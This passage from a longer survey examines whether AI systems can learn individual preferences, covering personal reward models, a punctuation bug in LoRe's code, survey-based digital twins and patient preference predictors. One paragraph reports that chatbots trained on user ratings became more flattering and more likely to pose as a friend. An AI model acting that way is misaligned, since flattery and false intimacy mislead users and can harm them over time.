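where w̄ is the same for everyone and δ_u is rater *u*'s deviation. These play the same roles as *m* and *d(u)* did for travellers. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves a pure shared default, so the change in accuracy shows what the personal part contributes.

Eldagla and colleagues used PRISM and a newer dataset, Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Its 3,603 raters, from five countries, repeatedly chose the best of four answers, a median of 67 times each. Eldagla and colleagues took 200 raters who had judged answers in English, with a median of 225 pairs each. Each choice of one answer over three others gives three pairs, so 225 pairs probably represent about 75 choices. They kept a fifth of Community Alignment's conversation turns for testing. For PRISM, they used the dataset's own split,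 which left 1,029 raters with a median of 15 test pairs each.

An existing reward model, used as the starting point, predicted 64.0% of the held-out choices on Community Alignment. Learning from the raters raised this by 3.0 percentage points, and all of the gain came from the shared direction. The personal deviations contributed −0.07 ± 0.19 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

A method that penalises large deviations to avoid fitting noise can produce such a result by shrinking them too much. Eldagla and colleagues found no gain when they varied the penalty or removed it. They also found none among the 37 raters with at least 250 pairs each.

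They then fitted the model to 140 raters and tried to adapt it to the other 60. The shared direction alone predicted 66.6% of the new raters' choices, almost 3 points better than the original reward model. Using five of a new rater's pairs to learn a personal deviation from that direction lowered accuracy to 65.4%, and using 50 pairs lowered it to 66.1%. These differences are similar in size to the variation between runs, but adaptation did not improve accuracy in either case.

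The −0.0007 figure applies only to Community Alignment. In PRISM, a direction fitted to one rater predicted that rater's choices no better than a direction fitted to another rater.

### Preferences planted on purpose

Eldagla and colleagues tested whether the method could find personal preferences at all by creating 60 artificial raters who liked some qualities in an answer and disliked others. All of them judged the same pool of answers, and for 37% of the distinct pairs at least two raters made opposite choices. Each artificial rater judged 240 pairs on average, about as many as each real rater.

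In a second check, they kept PRISM's real answers but replaced part of the preferences, so that one group of raters favoured a chosen direction and the other group opposed it. The table shows how many held-out choices the method predicted.

| Raters | One shared direction | Personal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 60 artificial raters | 52% | 91% |
| PRISM, nothing planted | 57% | 54% |
| PRISM, opposed preferences planted | 57% | 83% |
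| Community Alignment, real choices | 67% | 67% |

So the method can find strong personal preferences, even with about 15 pairs per person. The test doesn't show whether it can find weak ones, because even the weakest planted preference was strong. It was half as large as the typical difference between two real answers. The model represents each answer with 4,096 numbers. If real differences were spread evenly over them, the part along any one direction would be only 1/64 of the whole, and the planted preference would be about 32 times as large as that part. Real differences are not spread evenly, so the true ratio may be smaller.

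The artificial raters were also unusually consistent, because Eldagla and colleagues left out pairs that a rater would have scored almost equally. Even so, the method matched only about half of the raters to their own direction rather than someone else's.

### The brackets around the rejected answers

Eldagla and colleagues also ran LoRe on Community Alignment, where it did 3.2 points worse than the original reward model. LoRe had nearly memorised the training choices, predicting 99.5% of them correctly, but it predicted only 61% of new ones.

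While preparing this comparison, Eldagla and colleagues found a bug in LoRe's published code. The code stored the preferred answer as plain text and the rejected one as a list, which added brackets and quotation marks, so a model could pick the winner by its punctuation. LoRe predicted about 98% of held-out choices with the bug and about 59% without it, no better than the original reward model. The researchers say LoRe's developers confirmed in private correspondence that the bug had affected their reported accuracies.

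It is not clear how the bug produced the published figures, because 71.0% is well short of 98%. The brackets were also the same for every rater, so they should have helped a pooled model trained on the same files. But an independent comparison also fails to reproduce LoRe's advantage. Lee and colleagues retrained several methods with the same small language model and obtained these accuracies:

| Raters | Pooled model | LoRe | Lee and colleagues' method |
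|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, very diverse | 90.4% | 89.0% | 95.3% |
| 40 people rating summaries of Reddit posts | 60.9% | 61.7% | 62.9% |
| PRISM, about nine training pairs each | 60.1% | 60.0% | 61.8% |

Lee and colleagues' own method represents each rater by a range of plausible weights instead of a single estimate, and gives less influence to pairs on which the prediction is uncertain. It outperforms the pooled model by about 5 points for simulated raters and 2 for real ones. The gain on PRISM may not come entirely from the personal weights, because the method also changes how the model trains. When they restored the ordinary training objective but kept the personal weights, accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below the pooled model.

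### Asking the same people again

Apart from PReF's test on 28 volunteers, these studies only predict choices that raters had already made. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the original PRISM participants two years later to try chatbots trained on their own ratings. Each participant talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which. One was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and another was the same model after further training on everyone's PRISM ratings. The third had the same training plus a short learned code for each participant, and the fourth received a written description of the participant instead of extra training.

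After seeing one answer from each chatbot, participants chose the personally trained one 31.8% of the time, the pooled one (trained on everyone's ratings) 28.5%, the original 22.0% and the one with the description 17.7%. The difference between the personal and pooled chatbots was borderline statistically significant. After a full conversation, participants rated the pooled chatbot 4.3 points out of 100 above the original and the personal one 5.8 points above it. Pooled training achieved about three-quarters of the personal chatbot's improvement without being tailored to the individual user.

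This is the best evidence here that personal weights help real people, though the effect is small. It doesn't contradict the null result on PRISM. Kirk and colleagues retrained the language model, whereas Eldagla and colleagues only reweighted the features of an existing one. A difference of 1.5 points out of 100 would also be easy to miss with 15 test pairs per rater.

The description probably did badly partly because it shortened the answers. The odds that participants chose a chatbot were 1.57 times as high for each additional 100 characters in its first answer. After accounting for length, the description no longer lowered a chatbot's chance of being the favourite, while the personally trained chatbot still had a significant advantage over the original.

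### What the raters have in common

The shared part of the ratings is robust within one group of raters. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment raters into two halves and fitted a direction to each. The direction from one half predicted 67.0% of the other half's choices, and the direction fitted to that other half predicted 67.2%.

The shared direction carries over less well to another dataset. When learned from PRISM, it predicted 59.8% of the choices in Community Alignment, which is worse than the original reward model. A developer who used it as a default would therefore have served the Community Alignment raters worse than one who kept the original model. The two datasets differ in their raters, questions and answers, and we can't tell which difference matters most.

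People may also share tastes that they wouldn't defend. Kirk and colleagues found that training on ratings made chatbots more flattering and more likely to present themselves as a friend, and that participants rated answers with these traits higher. The researchers warn that both traits could harm users in the long run. A default learned from quick ratings can therefore match what people choose but still differ from the norms they would accept on reflection.

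### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement depends on whether the raters are simulated or human. Personal weights bring large gains with simulated raters and small or no gains with human ones. Like the simulated residents in the household tests, simulated raters are consistent and differ from each other by design. They are also poor substitutes for particular people. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant and rank the same four conversations the participant had. It picked the participant's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

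Real people are less consistent. Participants in *PRISM-X* rated and ranked the four chatbots minutes apart, and the two methods produced the same favourite only 68.8% of the time. Ignoring ties, their ratings and rankings agreed on just under 80% of pairs, which is a rough ceiling on how accurately any model can predict such choices. A pooled model that already predicts 67% can therefore improve by at most about 12 points, and some of that improvement would come from better knowledge of what everyone likes.

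Noise also makes a real deviation less useful, because a deviation changes the prediction only when the shared preference is weak. Suppose the shared part of the score favours answer A by 0.3 and a rater's deviation favours B by 0.5. The rater then chooses B 55% of the time, so a perfect personal model is right 55% of the time and the default 45%. If one pair in ten is like this and the deviation never matters on the others, the perfect model adds one percentage point of accuracy overall. The Community Alignment test was precise enough to detect a gain of that size, but the model would first have had to learn the deviation accurately from perhaps 45 choices, after some were set aside for tuning and testing.

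The choice of measure may explain a little more. Eldagla and colleagues counted correct predictions, so a deviation that moves a rater's probability of choosing A from 90% to 60% doesn't affect their result. Shenfeld and colleagues used AUC-ROC, which depends on how a model orders pairs by its confidence, so it can detect such a change. But this alone seems unlikely to explain the difference between nothing and 10–15%. The number of choices can't explain the result on Community Alignment either, because each rater there supplied far more than the ten that PReF needed.

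Another possibility is that the features don't capture how people differ. Eldagla and colleagues took theirs from a reward model trained without distinguishing between raters, so the training did little to encourage features that represent those differences. In an experiment with 500 simulated users, Barreto and colleagues found that adjusting the weights on features learned this way did no better than an ordinary pooled model. Features learned by distinguishing between raters predicted about 70% of the users' choices. The planted preferences can't rule out this explanation, because Eldagla and colleagues built them from the same features that their method uses. The method would have missed any preference in the real data that those features don't capture, and the checks didn't test for such preferences.

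Some personal preferences may also be counted in the shared part. Kirk and colleagues point out that a pooled model can learn which answers suit which questions, and people with different tastes ask different questions. If people who ask about prayer tend to want religious answers, the model can give such answers without knowing anything about the person. The model is then predicting part of *d(u)* from the question, but that part is counted as a default that depends only on the situation.

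### Answers too alike to divide people

Raters can't reveal a preference between answers they never see. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people, a separate group from the Community Alignment raters, to choose between answers edited to express different values, such as religious or secular ones. People in the same country differed in their choices. But when 21 language models answered the same questions in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. In 60–80% of cases, a set of four answers from one model contained none that expressed traditional values, or none that put security first.

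PRISM has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues labelled its answers as someone with a given set of values would, then trained models on the labels. The models hardly changed. When they replaced the answers with ones written to differ from each other, the retrained models expressed the intended values better than the untrained ones in about 70–90% of comparisons. PRISM's raters may therefore disagree about much that their ratings don't record, just as travellers' choices don't show how much weight they give to price if every flight costs the same.

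This explanation works less well for Community Alignment, because Zhang and colleagues designed it to offer contrasting answers and Eldagla and colleagues still found no personal part. The restriction to English may have removed some of the differences. The survey may also overstate individual differences, because each person saw only 20 questions, about seven for each of the two main value scales. Even if everyone had chosen at random among the three edited answers, about a quarter would have scored more than 0.2 from the middle of a 0-to-1 scale. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) gives some evidence that individual differences matter when they are tested directly. General reward models picked the answer that suited a particular user more often than chance, but much less often than an almost perfect reference judge.

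Eldagla and colleagues note that their result concerns what one method can recover from these data, and that weaker or differently encoded preferences may exist. The result is also limited evidence about travellers, because a rater who picks the longer of two free answers gives up a few seconds of reading, while a traveller who picks the faster flight may give up hundreds of euros. The Dutch travellers differed mainly in how much they minded paying, and most chatbot ratings involve no payment. Someone who values an hour three times as highly as another person could easily prefer the same explanation of a visa rule. *PRISM-X* did ask participants what they would hypothetically pay for each chatbot, and they valued personal training at 10 cents a week more than pooled training.

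## Predicting one person from 500 survey answers

A digital twin is a language model that receives a person's past answers and responds to new questions as that person. Those answers give a much fuller record of the person than chatbot ratings, which show little beyond which responses they liked. An agent with a good twin of its user could work out the user's weights without asking about each one.

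For *Twin-2K-500* (2025), Toubia, Gui and colleagues surveyed 2,058 Americans, who each spent almost two and a half hours answering about 500 questions on demographics, personality, reasoning, and attitudes to money and risk. A few weeks later, they answered 88 of the questions again. The researchers had each person's digital twin predict the answers to those 88 without seeing them.

A yes-or-no prediction counted as right or wrong. On a scale, a prediction lost marks in proportion to its distance from the real answer, so a twin that answered 6 when the person had answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scored 0.83. The twins' average accuracy was 71.7%. People who answered the same questions twice matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of 81.7%, so the twins reached 88% of people's consistency with themselves. That 88% makes the twins seem better at predicting each person than they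 were, because random guessing scored 59.2%, which is 72% by the same division.

### Nineteen new studies

An overlapping team at Columbia University then gave the twins a harder test. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues invited the participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes that the team had registered in advance, such as willingness to share a news article, interest in a job and attitudes to hiring algorithms. The team created each twin by giving OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a prompt containing the person's answers to more than 500 questions. For comparison, they also tried the model with only 14 demographic facts about each person and with no personal information.

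| What the predictor had | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | about 0 |

For the second measure, Peng and colleagues correlated the twins' answers with the real ones across participants for each outcome, then averaged the correlations over outcomes. The correlation for an outcome is high if people who gave higher answers than others have twins that also gave higher answers than other twins.

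Adding hundreds of answers about someone's personality and reasoning to their age, income, politics and other demographics did not detectably improve accuracy. It raised the correlation to 0.20, but that is still about as weak as the correlation between height and intelligence. The model without personal information has a correlation above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, which shifted the model's answers and theirs in the same direction. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better than GPT-4.1.

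### Five travellers and one default

The two measures can give completely different results. Suppose five people rate from 1 to 7 how willing they are to change planes to save $60, and three predictors guess their ratings.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Eve | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answer | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | | |
| Same default for all | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.87 | none |
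| Right order, one too high | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Right answers, wrong people | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0.73 | 0 |

The default has the highest accuracy, but it doesn't show that Ana and Eve want different flights. The predictor in the next row gets every person's answer wrong but ranks people correctly by how willing they are. The last predictor reproduces the group's answers perfectly but assigns most of them to the wrong people.

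An agent with a single user doesn't need to rank her against strangers, but it does need to learn whether she departs from the default and in which direction. Correlation is a better guide to that than accuracy, since the agent can get the default's accuracy without a twin. A constant error is also easy to fix. An agent that knows the general average can subtract one from every prediction in the third row and be right about all five people, but it can't correct the default for Ana without learning something about her.

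A correlation of 0.20 doesn't help much with this. Even the best possible combination of the twin's prediction and the default reduces the squared error by 0.20², or 4%, and the typical error by about 2%. If answers follow a bell curve, the agent will place a person on the correct side of the average 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Some outcomes were much easier to predict than others. For participants' ratings of how much they felt a lack of control, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555. Accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907, which does not reflect most of the improvement.

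### The average answer beats the twin

A natural baseline for a twin is a predictor that gives everyone the average answer. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) tested this baseline on both sets of data, calculating each average from other participants' answers. On the repeated questions, the average scored 75.6% and the twins 72.7% in the paper's reconstruction of the original scoring. The average's score is 92.6% of people's consistency with themselves, which is higher than the twins' 88%. On the new Columbia studies, the average scored 76.9% and the twins 75.8%.

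The comparison isn't quite even, because the average requires other people's answers to the same question, which the twins didn't have. A company whose agents handle thousands of similar requests would often have such data, though, and would do better to use the measured default for those requests.

The twins' predictions do contain some information specific to each person. Ahn and colleagues subtracted each question's average from the real and predicted answers to isolate personal deviations. The Columbia twins explained 4.4% of the variance in people's real deviations. When the researchers paired each participant with somebody else's predictions, the figure fell below 0.04%.

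### What people repeat a month later

The repeated questions let us check whether twins fail to predict personal deviations because those deviations are mostly whims. Ahn and colleagues estimate that 61.2% of the variance in deviations is stable between the two occasions and 38.8% is noise. The twins in *Twin-2K-500* explained 5.3% of the variance, so most of what they missed was stable and could in principle have been predicted.

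Some of the apparent stability may come from people remembering their answers, since a month is not long. But memory seems unlikely to account for most of it, because people had answered hundreds of questions over several weeks.

The stable part also divides into something like *d(u)* and *i(u,c)*, with questions in place of situations. A person's general tendency to answer higher or lower than others accounts for 6.4 of the 61.2 points. The other 54.8 belong to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do and coriander less. The questions range from carbon taxes to the odds in a lottery, so nobody would expect one tendency to affect all the answers. Someone who hated layovers on every trip would still count as having a question-specific deviation if only one question mentioned layovers. The large question-specific share is therefore not evidence that most people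 are like Ines, whose value of time depends on the trip.

A person's own earlier answer recovers 58% of this question-specific part, while the twin recovers about a tenth.

### Twins answer like types

When a twin departs from the average, it tends to move towards the typical answer for a kind of person. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, gave two models descriptions of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, including their countries and personal values, and asked the models 15 of the survey's attitude questions. The descriptions explained 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in the real people's. The models' answers correlated 0.55 to 0.59 with the typical answer for someone of that description, but only 0.26 to 0.28 with that person's actual answer. The models also relied on few traits at a time. When Suchecki and Florès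 withheld the most influential trait, the second most influential took its place on 13 of the 15 questions.

The Columbia twins had far longer records and behaved similarly. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average were closer to the answers of twins given only demographics than to those of the people they represented. Such a twin is a narrower shared default, one for everyone with the same few traits. This can be useful, for example when an agent learns that a traveller flies mainly for business, but the model's answers depend on those traits far more than people's answers do.

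A model's estimate of the typical answer can itself be badly wrong. Toubia and colleagues asked people twice whether they would accept a vaccine with a 5% risk of death to avoid a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% refused each time, but only 4% of the twins did. Zhang and Ma repeated the exercise with other models in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), and the highest of the five refusal rates they report was 9.4%. An agent that relied on the twins would treat acceptance as a safe default, even though people are almost evenly split.

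Digital twins can reproduce an average effect and still predict individuals poorly. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reexamined 12 experiments from the original survey, each of which compared two versions of a problem. One experiment described the same choice in terms of either gains or losses, which shifts people's willingness to gamble. The twins reproduced that shift at roughly its real size, but among people who saw the same version, the correlation between twin and person was 0.003. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028.

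Training a model on people's answers can make the spread of its predictions more realistic without making it better at predicting individuals. In the Columbia data, Ahn and colleagues found that such training raised the spread of the twins' answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the share of the variance in deviations that the twins recovered through question-specific differences fell from 4.3% to 1.7%. Like the last predictor in the invented example, the trained model produced a plausible range of answers but assigned many of them to the wrong people.

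### Would you buy it at this price?

Most of these questions ask for opinions, which people can hold without giving anything up. Forty of the repeated questions are closer to a traveller's problem, because a yes means giving up some of one good for another. Each shows a product and a price, such as a pack of chicken fajita strips for $11.96, and asks whether the person would buy it, though the money is imaginary.

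In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), Deng, Ye and Candogan tested predictions for 30 people and 20 products. The people answered twice and gave the same answer in 85% of cases. Given each person's full record, a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, correctly predicted 57% of the first set of answers and 56% of the second. The researchers then replaced the record with a profile of two traits, restraint in spending and a liking for unusual brands, plus written rules for when each trait should matter. The profile used seven of the person's answers, and accuracy rose to 62% and 63%. Three other models, including the larger GPT-5.4, were right between 59% and 61% of the time with the full record.

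Even so, little of this success came from knowing the individual. Deng and colleagues also trained simple decision trees on other people's purchases of other products. A tree that used the product's features and the two traits was right 68.5% of the time. It was still right 65.2% of the time when given the traits of randomly chosen other people, so the correct traits added 3.3 percentage points. A tree that used the seven answers directly did as well with the wrong person's answers as with the right person's.

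The gap between 65% and 85% is a rough estimate of how much there is to learn about individuals here. It is probably too large, because the tree had no data on these products, and a default based on other people's answers about the same fajita strips would do better. But the 85% also understates how well a model could do, because it reflects chance variation in a person's answers on two occasions. A model that predicted everyone's usual answer would be affected by that variation on only one occasion, so it could score up to about 92%.

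Not all of that distance comes from weights, either. A vegetarian will refuse the chicken at any price, and someone with no dog won't buy dog food, no matter how freely they spend. Such facts make a person's answers highly repeatable without revealing what a dollar is worth to them. The study can't separate the effects of these facts from differences in how much people mind paying.

The content of a person's record matters as well as its length. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026), Ye, Deng and Candogan split each of 100 people's records into three profiles, covering background, reasoning and values. The values profile included budgets, patience, attitudes to risk and earlier statements about what the person would pay. Adding it to the other two raised accuracy on the pricing questions by 3.4 points for one model and 2.6 for another, while the reasoning profile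 brought no significant gain. Part of the benefit may come from having more information, but more information about a person doesn't always help. The same addition lowered accuracy by 7 and 11 points on a task about sunk costs.

### Small differences or the wrong questions

One reading of these results is that personal deviations are small, which left little for a twin to detect. On a scale where a perfect prediction has an error of 0 and the worst possible one an error of 100, the average answer to the repeated questions is off by 24 points, and a person's own answer from a month earlier is off by 18. Replacing this default with the person's earlier answer therefore removes only a quarter of the error. Small deviations would also fit the null result on chatbot ratings.

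That comparison makes the deviations look smaller than they are, because the earlier answer is itself noisy. The stable part of the variance is larger than the noise, and on the pricing questions, people's own earlier answers predicted their later ones far better than anything the researchers could infer from the rest of the record. So the evidence better fits the other reading, that the deviations are real but hard to infer from general questionnaires.

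Some of the difficulty lies with the models. Ahn and colleagues fitted ridge regression, an ordinary statistical method, to the records used to build the twins. It explained 15.4% of the variance in deviations on the repeated questions, about three times as much as the twins did. The regression had an advantage because it used other people's answers to each question to learn how the rest of a person's record relates to their answer. A better language model might work out more of those relations without seeing other people's answers.

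But 15.4% is only a quarter of the stable part, which suggests that much of the rest isn't in the records. The Columbia team reached a similar limit with a more flexible method. Even after training on 650 people's answers to the question being predicted, the correlation between its predictions and the remaining people's answers stayed below 0.29. A better method or more participants might improve the predictions, but neither result gives much reason to expect a general questionnaire to capture most of what is stable about a person.

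Twins predict better when the record contains information closely related to the question. The records included each person's party and ideology, and on the ten repeated questions about support for particular policies, the twins recovered about a quarter of the stable question-specific part. On 29 questions about other matters they recovered less than a hundredth, although people's answers were almost as stable. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey with more than 900 answers per person, and tested them on 183 other questions from the same survey. The best correlation across people was 0.59, about three times the Columbia figure. This higher correlation probably reflects the overlap between questions more than the quality of the twins, because the survey covers work, family and household equipment,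 and one fact about someone's household often implies another.

A traveller's past choices between cheap and fast flights are the closest equivalent to earlier survey answers. An agent may well learn more about what an hour is worth to her from a few of those choices than from 279 questions about her personality.

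## Treatment choices for patients who cannot speak

Unlike a traveller whose agent books the wrong flight, an unconscious patient can't give feedback that would improve the next decision. The patient may also never have made a choice like the one the doctors now face. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp and colleagues (2024) describe S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stopped at home. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state, and only artificial feeding keeps her alive. She left no advance directive, a document that records what treatment a person would want. Her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have chosen.

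Under the usual standard, substituted judgment, the person deciding for the patient, typically a relative, should choose as the patient would have chosen. The relative has to infer how the patient would have weighed staying alive against the burden of the treatment and of life afterward, a trade-off the patient left unstated.

### How often relatives are right

Nobody can ask S whether her husband guessed correctly, so researchers test how well relatives predict the choices of people who can still answer. In one scenario, a stroke has left you in a coma and dependent on a breathing machine, and after a few months the doctor thinks you are unlikely to wake. You say whether you would want the doctor to try to revive you if your heart stopped, and a relative, questioned separately, predicts your answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) pooled 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs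 of people and 151 scenarios, nearly all about treatment needed to keep the patient alive. Relatives and other chosen decision-makers were right 68% of the time.

Surrogates chosen by the patient predicted no better than those assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help. Some other studies found that discussion did help. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review that found a median agreement of 71%, includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which earlier conversations were associated with 29% higher accuracy. In a 1997 study of 60 pairs, relatives predicted better if they had listened to the patient talk about values with a researcher.

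The 68% doesn't measure how well relatives know the individual, because they could score that well just by knowing what most people want. A study of stroke decisions, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, allows a comparison. It asked 200 patients to choose between tPA, a clot-dissolving drug, and four alternatives, and asked their relatives to predict the choices. The table's percentages come from the study's counts and its overall rate of agreement.

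| tPA or... | Patients who made the majority's choice | Relatives who predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| no treatment | 97.5% | 96% |
| a procedure to remove the clot | 90.5% | 87% |
| a standard clinical trial | 78.5% | 74% |
| an adaptive clinical trial | 58% | 49% |

Relatives predicted patients' choices correctly 76.5% of the time overall. A stranger who always predicted the majority's choice would have been right 81% of the time. Relatives did worst on the question that divided patients most, which is where knowing the person should have helped most. That question may be an unfair test, since it concerned the design of clinical trials, which few families discuss.

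Relatives also seem to judge a patient's preferences less accurately when the outcome is disability than when it is death. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* measured the trade-off directly by comparing indifference points, where a person finds two options equally good. The error was about 15 points larger for physical or mental impairment than for death, though this rests on only 22 sets of answers.

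A relative may also know the patient's wish and set it aside. HealthDay's *Surrogates Less Likely to Recommend Life-Sustaining Treatment for Patients With Dementia* (2026) reports a survey in which 5,965 people advised on hypothetical patients. Without a directive, they recommended life-sustaining treatment for 38.9% of patients without dementia and 15.6% of those with it. A directive requesting treatment raised these figures to 66.3% and 41.0%. Respondents therefore did not recommend treatment for most patients with dementia who had requested it in writing. They may have thought the patient hadn't foreseen the dementia, or may have applied their own view of whether such a life is worth prolonging.

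### One rule for everybody

If relatives mostly know what people in general want, a rule based on public opinion might predict a patient's choice as well as they do. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) tried a rule which predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and doesn't want it otherwise. This rule is a shared default that varies only with the prognosis.

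In scenarios taken from the earlier studies, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and relatives 78.4%. But Shalowitz and colleagues could use only scenarios for which they had public opinion data, and many of these involved familiar topics such as comas and resuscitation. Relatives did ten percentage points better on these scenarios than in the studies as a whole, so the rule would probably also do worse on harder questions. The rule also fails people who disagree with the majority. In one national survey, 75% of adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery, and the rule treats the other 25% as if they had said the same.

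*Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients* (Rid and Wendler, 2014) describes a more detailed version, called a patient preference predictor. A representative sample of the public would answer 110 to 130 questions. Most would be about the respondents, including their age, religion, health and experience of hospitals. The rest would be about what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. A statistical model would learn which characteristics go with which treatment preferences. A doctor could then enter an unconscious patient's details, for example that she is a 57-year-old woman with a college education and a less than 1% chance of recovering her mental abilities.

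The treatment questions resemble the choice experiments on air travel. Many existing questionnaires ask whether people with a given illness would want, for example, gallbladder surgery, but the answer depends on what the surgery would achieve. Rid and Wendler would instead describe the patient's mental state beforehand, the burden of treatment, the likely outcome, its probability and how long it would last. Even without death as an outcome, the levels they propose for these features combine into 864 situations. No one could answer questions about all of them, so the model has to estimate how much each feature counts.

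Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first patient preference predictor that uses machine learning. They used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older people to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic data, another used the kind of information found in health records, and a third added personal preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners did, and the best was right 70.6% of the time.

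Predicting that everyone wants to be resuscitated would achieve most of that accuracy without a model. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues analysed responses from 1,469 people aged 58 and over in the Swiss part of the same survey, and 65.2% wanted to be resuscitated. If the two samples are similar, the simple prediction would be right about 65% of the time, and the best model adds perhaps five points to that.

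Meier and colleagues also found that only 9.3% of respondents knew roughly how likely a 70-year-old is to survive resuscitation outside a hospital. Those who did know were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse it. So two people who weigh survival and burden identically can give different answers because one of them has the odds wrong. A predictor trained on such answers will reproduce the mistake.

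It's debatable whether a predictor should always choose what the patient would have chosen. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, argue that it should look for the treatment that best fits the patient's values, even if the patient would have picked another. They wouldn't withhold a drip just because the patient had a morbid fear of needles. By the same reasoning, a predictor should correct for false beliefs about resuscitation. If so, accuracy at predicting survey answers, which all these studies measure, is not quite the right test.

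### Learning from one patient's records

In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed training a language model further on material from the individual patient. This personalized patient preference predictor, or P4, could draw on health records, questionnaires, emails and perhaps purchases. It would predict what treatment the patient would want, how she would want the decision to be made, and how strongly she would feel about each. S's own writing might indicate that she would want the feeding to continue, even if most women of her age and background would not.

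As of early 2026, Earp and colleagues had not finished a detailed prototype, but other researchers have tested whether a language model can learn medical trade-offs from a person's earlier choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 choices between two cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, limits on health and cost to the patient. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 correctly predicted 70.5% of the next 20. In a separate experiment, it was right 53% of the time after five choices, which is close to chance, and 64% after ten, but improved little with more choices. It did better when the two treatments differed more obviously.

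The 50 patients were synthetic, generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer, and may have been too alike to test personalization. In a 2026 follow-up, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, the same team describes earlier results of about 70% as predictions of average choices from homogeneous data. If the patients had the same weights, GPT-4 could have learned just as much from another patient's answers.

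The follow-up used 605 synthetic patients whose weights did differ. The team drew each patient's weights from a mixed logit model of real patients' decisions about kidney transplants. Each synthetic patient then made six choices, each between two kidneys that differed in how long they would work normally, how long they would work poorly, and how soon the patient could have them. GPT-4 predicted a held-out choice correctly 75.5% of the time after seeing one of the patient's other choices, 78.2% after three and 80.0% after five.

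So four extra choices added 4.5 points. It's harder to tell how much of the 75.5% reflected preferences particular to each patient. Everyone wants a kidney that lasts longer and comes sooner, and a model that predicts this for every patient will get many choices right without any information about the individual. Replacing a patient's choices with another patient's, as researchers did with the survey twins, would help to settle this.

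*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found less encouraging results when it tested language models on moral choices about which patient should receive a kidney. Showing the models 20 of a respondent's decisions produced little or no consistent improvement in predicting the others. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions was right 82.4% of the time, or 76.1% in a version that allowed for indecision. The 20 decisions therefore contained enough information to help predict the others, but the language models didn't use it. The digital twins built from survey answers also made less use of their records than ordinary regression did.

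Tests with real people are still very small. P4-DT, a personalized predictor from 2026 that learns from varied dilemmas, scored 81.7% in a test with 12 pairs of patients and relatives. With so few pairs, one unusual patient could move the average by up to eight points. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from Singapore, reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. Agreement is easier to achieve than prediction if people see the system's suggestion before they decide. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 people trained an agent to act as their proxy, but the study mainly explored what features they wanted and how much control they would keep.

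Supporters of the idea sometimes compare figures that measure different things. Earp and colleagues (2026) cite language models that imitated 1,052 people after long interviews, and suggest that about 85% accuracy in medicine would be much better than most relatives achieve. But the relatives' 68% is plain accuracy, while the models' 85%, like the survey twins' 88%, is accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers. If people repeated 80% of their answers, the models' plain accuracy would be 85% of 80%, or 68%, the same as the relatives'.

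### Values that change with the illness

P4-DT learns from varied dilemmas because its developers object to fixed value ratings, such as a single score for how much comfort matters to a patient. NUS Medicine's project also tries to capture how the importance of longevity, comfort, independence and not burdening others changes with the medical situation.

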